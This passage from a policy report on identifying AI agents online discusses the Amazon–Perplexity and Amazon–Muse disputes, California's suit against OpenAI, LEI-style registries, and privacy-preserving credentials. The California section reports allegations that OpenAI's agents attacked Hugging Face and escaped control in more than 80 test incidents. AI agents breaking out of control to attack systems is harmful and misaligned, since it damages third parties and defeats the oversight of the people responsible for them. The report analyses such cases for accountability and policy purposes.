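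The case has gone back to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. Perplexity can still lose, but for now Amazon has no court order to keep Comet out.

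Amazon wanted to know whether the person or the assistant was clicking, and a simple label on each request would have shown this. An LEI would not have helped, because Amazon knew which company made Comet and the shopper was logged in to an Amazon account.

Comet's maker also had a good reason not to use the label, since Amazon had already said it would not let the assistant in. A European broker earned a commission on every trade, so a client that got an LEI could expect the broker to serve it. An agent that identifies itself to a website has no such assurance, because the website's owner may want to keep out even a well-behaved agent for commercial reasons. Amazon, for example, has complained that shopping agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. If the law required agents to identify themselves but left websites free to reject every agent that did, honest operators would have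 less reason to comply.

In September Amazon also blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta. Constantin reports that Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta, which had declined a request to remove Amazon from the product, says Muse cannot see people's passwords. Amazon blocked Muse without an identifier, but it says its earlier barrier against Comet lasted less than a day. A website that has to recognise agents by their behaviour may need to keep updating its barriers.

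### California and a known operator

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, almost four months after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack.

The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It relies on two state laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California says that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27. The other law covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered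 changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state argues that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, putting critical infrastructure and the public at risk.

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on these claims.

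An agent ID would have shown that the agent was OpenAI's, which nobody disputes. To decide whether OpenAI was careless, the court will need to know what warnings the company had, how it isolated its tests and who was watching them. The court can learn this from logs and internal messages but not from an identifier.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total would depend heavily on what counts as one violation. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack counts, the two defendants together would owe $3.5 million. If each of the 53 or more incidents that OpenAI allegedly did not disclose counts, they would owe about $265,000. If each customer who relied on a misleading statement counts, they could owe far more. The orders may therefore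 matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

The two lawsuits also differ in who could be held responsible. In Amazon's case, a user, a software company and a website all had some control over what happened, and the appeals court treated the user as the one who accessed the store. In California's case, OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and set their task, so there was no outside user to share the blame. Most disputes will probably look more like Amazon's. If the restaurant chain's purchasing agent misreads an order, the chain may blame the company that sold it the agent, and that company may blame the model provider. With an identity binding, the mill knows whom to bill, but the binding does not settle how the chain, the agent's seller and the model provider should divide the loss.

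### What governments ask for

Governments have started to ask for agents that people can identify, but most of these requests are voluntary.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit what their agents can do, give them traceable, manageable identities, and make particular people accountable for them. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it is not itself illegal, but Singaporean law still applies to what an operator's agents do.

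The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on the subject in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, check their credentials and control what they may do. NIST writes standards but does not enforce them. They can become binding in practice if a regulator adopts them or a large customer writes them into its contracts. ISO's standard for the LEI similarly had little force until financial regulators required the code.

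A US intelligence official has also called for agents to have "birth certificates", though the proposal has no legal force. Taken literally, a birth certificate would record where an agent came from. The mill would still need to know who controls it now, since anyone can buy an agent from one company and run it with their own instructions.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the rule does not require providers to say who operates the AI. If the purchasing agent emails a clerk at the mill, the clerk should learn that an AI wrote the message, but the rule may not apply if the agent fills in an order form that only the mill's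 software reads.

The AI Act also sets up a public database of high-risk AI systems. Each entry describes a system and its provider, so the mill could not use it to identify which of the restaurant chain's 100 copies had placed an order.

None of these measures requires anyone to refuse an agent that has no identifier. The "No LEI, no trade" rule required firms to refuse trades for clients without an LEI, which led hundreds of thousands of companies to register within three months.

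### Operators who mean harm

Criminals will not register their agents honestly. They can leave out the identifier, steal someone else's, or set up a shell company like Golden Sheaf and register in its name. The companies that rushed to get an LEI in 2017 wanted to keep trading legally and had put off the paperwork. Their behaviour shows that refusing unregistered companies works on those that are late or reluctant, but not that it stops fraudsters.

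Supporters of identifiers can reply that the system can work even if criminals don't comply, because a fraudster's agent has fewer places to act if banks and shops refuse unidentified agents. This reply is convincing when the agent needs something from a service that can refuse it, and nearly all similar services refuse too. An agent that steals card numbers eventually has to spend the money somewhere, and a payment network can impose one rule on all the merchants and banks that use it. If only half of the flour mills ask for an identifier, a fraudster will go to the other half, and total fraud may hardly change.

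The reply fails when the agent does not need permission. Turning away unidentified visitors would not have kept the intruders out of Hugging Face, because they did not enter as visitors. The reply also fails for most scam messages, since email systems accept mail from strangers and would be much less useful if they did not.

A stolen identity works only until its owner revokes it, and the restaurant chain would have good reason to do so quickly, because the thief's orders would appear under the chain's name.

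A shell company has no such victim to revoke its identity, but it costs money to set up. Suppose a fraudster pays $500 to set up and register a company, whose agent then takes in $100 an hour by cheating suppliers. If the suppliers take three days to share reports of the fraud and refuse the agent, the fraudster collects $7,200 and can afford to start again. If they refuse it after four hours, the fraudster collects $400 and loses $100 overall. An identifier can therefore help even when it leads only to a shell, because without one the fraudster could return under a new name for free.

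This works only if victims report the agent and other suppliers see the reports. An LEI record has no field for complaints about a company's conduct. Its challenge system corrects wrong names and addresses, but Golden Sheaf's were right. A scheme for agents would need a separate way to share warnings. It would also need a way to remove false ones, because a dishonest supplier could use them to get a competitor's agent refused everywhere.

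### Refusing harmless agents

Refusing unidentified agents also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a website receives a million visits from agents, 1% of them malicious, and 90% of the malicious agents carry no identifier. The refusal blocks 9,000 malicious visits. If half of the honest agents also have no identifier, it blocks 495,000 honest visits, or 55 for every malicious one. If only a fifth have none, the ratio falls to 22 to one. It approaches one to one when 99% of honest agents are identified.

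Refusing agents without identifiers is therefore very harmful in the early years of a scheme, when their owners have most likely never heard of it. Later, refusal harms honest users much less, although by then more criminals will probably have found ways to get an identifier.

Requiring even a well-established identifier would exclude some honest operators. A website that insisted on a current LEI would turn away every private person's shopping assistant, along with the many companies that have let their codes lapse.

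The Ninth Circuit took such costs seriously in Amazon's case. It said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost. Amazon could answer that shoppers whose assistants it blocks can still visit the store themselves. That is a small inconvenience for most people, but a much larger one for someone who relies on an assistant because of a disability.

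ESMA's temporary relief may be a better model for introducing agent identifiers. For six months, brokers could serve a client without an LEI if the client had started applying for one, and regulators began to insist on the LEI only after most clients had registered. A bank could, for example, accept small payments from an unidentified agent while its operator's application was pending.

A service can also ask for security from agents whose operators it cannot identify. The mill could show its prices to any agent, deliver on credit to agents with a verified operator, and ask the rest to pay in advance. A wrong order from an unidentified agent would then cost the mill very little, because the mill would already have the money when it shipped the flour.

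## Individuals, privacy and control of access

Suppose Clara, a freelance translator in Lyon, has an AI agent that orders her medicine, looks for work and searches for flats. As a private person, she cannot get an LEI, so her agent has none to show.

### Sole traders and private people

People acting in a business capacity are an exception, according to GLEIF (2024). The Regulatory Oversight Committee clarified the conditions for this exception on 30 September 2015 and, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2015), wanted issuers to apply the rule more consistently.

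That November, the Polish issuer KDPW began giving codes to people who run businesses, according to its *Can individuals who carry out business activities apply for an LEI?* The registration service RapidLEI accepts sole proprietors only if they are listed individually in a business register. So Clara could probably get a code for her translation business if a register lists it, but the code would be unrelated to her medicine. It would also put her name and business address in an open database, which could reveal where she lives if, like many sole traders, she works from home.

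A company register can sometimes identify the firm that runs a personal agent. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, gives Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as examples of agents that companies run as a service. A website could learn that a visitor came from Muse, but it could not tell Muse users apart. Other people run agents such as OpenClaw on their own machines, with no company in between.

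### Three websites compare records

Anyone can look up a bank's LEI without harming the bank, because the public record shows its name, addresses and parent companies but not its trades. A personal agent would take its identifier to every website it visited, and each website would keep a record of what the agent did there.

Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and filters their traffic, already offers an identity service. According to Fortune (2026), it gives users a permanent web address that they can assign to several agents, so that merchants know who they are dealing with. Users can choose a pseudonym, but if they use the same one everywhere, others can still link their activities.

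Suppose Clara's agent uses the permanent pseudonym K7 on three websites:

| Website | Its record of K7 |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Orders insulin every month for Clara Morel, at her address in Lyon |
| Job board | Wants a full-time job in Brussels from May, without her current clients finding out |
| Rental site | Wants a one-bedroom flat in Brussels from 1 May, for up to €900 a month |

Only the pharmacy knows Clara Morel's name, but if the three websites compare records, they can match the K7 entries in seconds. Each would then know her name, that she takes insulin, that she plans to move to Brussels in May and that she can pay €900 in rent. A landlord might turn her down because of her health, and a data broker could sell news of her job search to the clients she wanted to keep it from.

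Flanagan (2026) argues in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that agents may reveal more about people than website tracking does. Browsing records might show that somebody looked at several airlines. An agent's instructions could show that the same person needed a cheap flight to a job interview, had a medical condition the flight had to suit, and didn't want their employer to know about the interview.

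### Who learns what

Several designs try to make someone answerable for an agent without creating a record like K7's. They differ in what the website learns and in who could still find out the rest:

| Design | What the website learns | Who can name the person | If that party is breached or compelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public operator name | The operator's legal name | Everyone | The name is already public |
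| Different pseudonym for each site | That the same customer has returned | The agent's provider, which holds the account | The provider's records could connect the pseudonyms and name the customer |
| Personhood credential | That a verified person is responsible | Nobody, from the credential alone | The issuer could reveal who enrolled, but not where they used the credential |
| Name in escrow | A pseudonym, and that someone holds the name | The escrow holder | A court order could reveal one name, and a breach could reveal all of them |

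**Public names** suit companies. In its principles for responsible AI bots, Cloudflare asks companies to publish the legal entity behind each bot and a point of contact. The website only has to trust whoever checked the name. A public name would be worse for Clara than K7, because the job board and the rental site would know her name from the start.

**A different pseudonym for each site** would stop the three websites from simply matching entries. The agent's provider could make each pseudonym by combining a secret number, Clara's account number and the website's name, and turning the result into a short fingerprint. The pharmacy would see the same fingerprint each month, but the job board would see an unrelated one.

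Rijo reports that Cloudflare's "Hashed User ID" lets a website act against one abusive account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. How much privacy a hash gives depends on what goes into it. If a provider sent every website the same hash, the websites could match it as easily as they could match K7. If the provider hashed only the customer's email address, a website with a list of email addresses could hash each one and look for a match.

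Even good pseudonyms may not stop websites from linking their records. Suppose the rental site deals with 50,000 agents a day, or about 35 a minute, and 1% of them want a flat in Brussels. If Clara's agent visits the job board and the rental site within the same minute, the rental site will have on average only 0.35 other visitors looking for a Brussels flat in that minute, so the two websites could often guess that their records belong to the same person. Clara's provider can also see everything her agent does, so she has to trust the provider to keep those records safe.

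**Personhood credentials** prevent the provider from connecting a pseudonym with a name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to link its uses on different websites, even if the websites and the issuer work together.

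Clara might show her passport once to a credential issuer. When her agent signed up with the rental site, her software would prove that she held a valid credential she had not yet used there. It would use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. If the agent then posted fake adverts, the site could suspend Clara's pseudonym, and she could not open a new account with the same credential.

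The website has to trust the issuer not to invent people or give someone two credentials, and Clara has to trust the issuer to protect whatever information it kept from her passport check. Adler and colleagues also warn that a government issuing credentials might force websites to hand over their records. Those records would identify Clara by her delivery address, even though the credential would not. The credential also doesn't prevent tracking through a browser or a reused email address.

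*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), goes further in protecting anonymity. An outside body, called an anchor, checks an operator and vouches for its bot. The website learns which anchor vouched for the bot, but not which bot it is. The website can limit each bot to, say, 100 requests an hour, but cannot keep a list of banned bots or connect one visit with the next. It therefore gives up more control than it would with a personhood credential, which lets it ban a customer who comes back. The draft is at an early stage and has had little security analysis.

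Chan and colleagues suggested **escrow**, in which the name can still be obtained through an intermediary. Model providers already do something similar with their customers' account details.

A single escrow holder would be an attractive target for thieves and governments. It could encrypt the names and split the key among three bodies, such as a court, a regulator and a consumer group, so that any two could recover it. Suppose the key is 12. The holder draws the line y = 12 + 5x and gives the three bodies its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 22 and 27. Any two bodies can draw the line and read the key at x = 0, but one body alone cannot, because many lines pass through a single point. A thief would have to break into two bodies, but a government might still be able to order two to cooperate.

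### The case for knowing more

Suppose Clara's agent mistakenly books a guesthouse for five nights at €90 a night, and she never arrives. With a personhood credential, the guesthouse owner could ban her but would have no way to bill her. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Legal theories that hold people liable for their agents require someone the victim can sue, and the credential does not reveal who that is. With escrow, the guesthouse owner could ask a court for the name, though few would do so over €450. A deposit would be more practical for a loss this small, but not for a large fraud or a leak of medical records.

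Clara may need redress too, for instance if her agent cancels her electricity contract. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends giving the customer a receipt for what the agent did and a way to challenge or undo it. He also recommends spending caps and a fresh confirmation before important actions. These still work when a service can't tell whether a person or an agent is using it.

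In a paper of 5 November 2026, Cloudflare listed 14 problems that agents cause and argued that nearly all of them fall on websites. For example, when a customer disputes a purchase, the website may have dealt only with the agent. Cloudflare wants websites to be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" the user as if that person had visited directly. It sells tools for doing this, but the problem is real. A website that can't tell one Muse user from another must either tolerate an abusive one or block them all.

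Websites also need to know whether 500 agents belong to 500 people or to one. If a concert hall limits each customer to two tickets, a tout with 500 agents could buy 1,000. If each agent had to show a personhood credential and the hall accepted five issuers, the tout could use at most five credentials of their own, one from each issuer, and buy ten tickets. The hall would not need to know the tout's name. But the tout could still pay other people to lend their credentials.

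Adler and colleagues give a similar example from auctions, where a buyer might use several false identities to make low offers and persuade the seller that an item is worth little. They also cite a 2017 US consultation on internet regulation that received nearly 18 million comments from bots. In both cases, knowing how many people were involved would help, even without knowing who they were.

### Who decides which agents get in

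An identifier is useful to Clara only if websites accept it, so whoever keeps the list of acceptable agents has a lot of power. Operators apply to join Cloudflare's directory by filling in a form, according to the company's *The age of agents*. Mastercard has a scheme like Visa's for recognising registered shopping agents, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*.

A large company can deal with several such applications, but two students who write a free shopping agent may have no registered company, no payment contract and nobody to answer a reviewer's questions. If a platform that protects thousands of shops turned them down, their agent could lose access to all those shops at once. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, criticises Cloudflare's design because the company would both provide the entry point and decide who may use it.

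EFF (2026) objects to cryptographic identification of bots more generally. It argues that websites could use such identification to block attackers, but also competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid. This would shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups, among others. Websites can already block bots they recognise, but reliable signatures would make it much easier to admit only approved bots.

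Signatures arguably help small developers. Meunier (2025) points out in *Web bot auth Glossary* that without one, an agent can be recognised by its own block of internet addresses, but this is expensive and takes specialist knowledge to set up. A signing key costs almost nothing. The students would benefit from one as long as websites judged their agent by its behaviour and not by whether a platform had approved it.

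Default settings also matter, because many small websites never change them. The agent company TinyFish reported that Cloudflare planned to change its defaults on 15 September 2026 to block AI agents on pages with adverts. The change would apply to new domains and to existing free customers who had not adjusted their settings. Website owners could override the block, but an agent's developer could not.

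Identity checks can exclude users too. According to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, about 850 million people have no official identification document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Credentials from other kinds of issuer might help some of them. Making the credential voluntary would not fully protect the rest, because if most honest people's agents carried one, website operators would start to treat any agent without one as suspicious.

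Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) acknowledges a related risk in anonymous proofs. A system that can prove "this visitor solved a puzzle" could later be used to require proof of a recent device or an Apple or Google account. The company says a system can have only two of three properties, which are being decentralised, anonymous and accountable. An anonymous and accountable system would probably need somebody to make and enforce its rules, which again raises the question of who that should be.

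### How well the LEI limits its gatekeepers

The LEI's issuers have much less power than this. Any legal entity that enters into a financial transaction is eligible for a code, so an issuer does not judge whether a company deserves access to a market. Open data, portable codes and public oversight further limit the issuers' power.

Competition between issuers is uneven. GLEIF publishes a figure for how far a single issuer dominates each market. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 97.4% in China, 81.8% in the United States and 14.9% in Luxembourg. GLEIF gives no formula. The figure could be the largest issuer's share, or it could be the sum of every issuer's squared share, a common measure of concentration. If it is the second, the largest issuer's share *s* lies within these limits, where *H* is the published figure:

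H ≤ s ≤ √H

On either reading, the leading issuer in each country manages 97% to 99% of Chinese codes, 82% to 90% of American ones and 15% to 39% of those in Luxembourg. Although there are 39 issuers worldwide, a Chinese company has little practical choice among them.

Portability has worked better in at least one case. The Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing LEIs in the same quarter, and the codes it managed in Croatia moved to a newly accredited issuer, Financijska agencija. GLEIF counted 2,217 codes leaving the exchange and 2,216 arriving at the new issuer. The companies kept their codes, so their banks did not have to change anything.

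But few companies seem to move by choice. The next four largest outflows came to about 4,500 codes, or 0.15% of active LEIs. Most companies may be satisfied with their issuer, or may think a small saving on the fee isn't worth the effort. The right to leave probably puts more pressure on an issuer that fails badly than on one that is slightly too expensive.

Some of this would carry over to agents. PPC Land describes a registry format from Cloudflare that would let different organisations publish lists of agents and let websites choose which lists to use. The lists could be as open as LEI records without exposing people like Clara. In its account of the proposal, Cloudflare says the signatures can distinguish the businesses that build agents on Amazon's platform without identifying individual users. If one organisation turned the students down, they could apply to another, but they would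 still have no public overseer to complain to, apart from ordinary competition authorities.

Competition among anchors also makes anonymous credentials less private, a problem that LEIs don't have. If one anchor vouches for a million agents, a website that sees the anchor's name can tell only that a visitor is one of a million. If 100 anchors share those agents equally, each visitor is one of 10,000. Rescorla and Barnes also want few anchors, or at least few different policies, so that bots need only a handful of credentials. They suggest letting a bot prove that it has a credential from one of several equivalent anchors without revealing which one. This would allow competition without reducing anonymity, but only if the anchors applied the same standards.

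### Why identify an agent at all?

Engineers at the IETF have not agreed on what identification is for. The charter in IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* limits the working group to authenticating the agent and puts the end user out of scope. Others want to record much more. In May 2026, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* proposed a session on the difficulty of holding anyone accountable when agents act across many services. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture*, a draft from the same month, describes records that an investigator could use to reconstruct the whole chain from the user's intent to the agent's action.

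The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, but it held a session on AUDIT at its San Francisco meeting late in the year. Flanagan, who also contributed to *Personhood credentials*, attended and asked afterwards why anyone wanted to identify agents. She lists four reasons: to settle who is liable, to serve agents better, to keep services secure and to protect business models. Each needs different information, and she thinks some may not require identification.

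When Clara's agent visits a rental site, the site needs to know only that the visitor is software to send it a plain list of flats instead of a page full of pictures. To prevent overload, the site needs to limit requests, which it can do with an anonymous credential. Before letting the agent sign a lease, it has to know who Clara is and that she authorised the agent to sign. If the site mainly wants people to see its adverts, knowing her name won't help, because the agent will skip them.

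Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that a website can know who a visitor is and still not know whether to allow access. In April Cloudflare wrote that there are "wanted bots" and "unwanted humans", and that an assistant booking concert tickets needs anonymity as much as a person does. Its November paper put more weight on holding the user accountable. The two positions are compatible if a website learns no more about the person behind an agent than it would from a direct visit.

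The audit proposal is harder to reconcile with privacy. A complete record of Clara's intentions would include her insulin, her move and the clients she didn't want to tell. An investigator might need part of it if her agent signed the wrong lease. Her provider could keep the record and release only the relevant part in a dispute. If the record travelled with every request, the pharmacy, the job board and the rental site would each see all of it without having to share data with one another.
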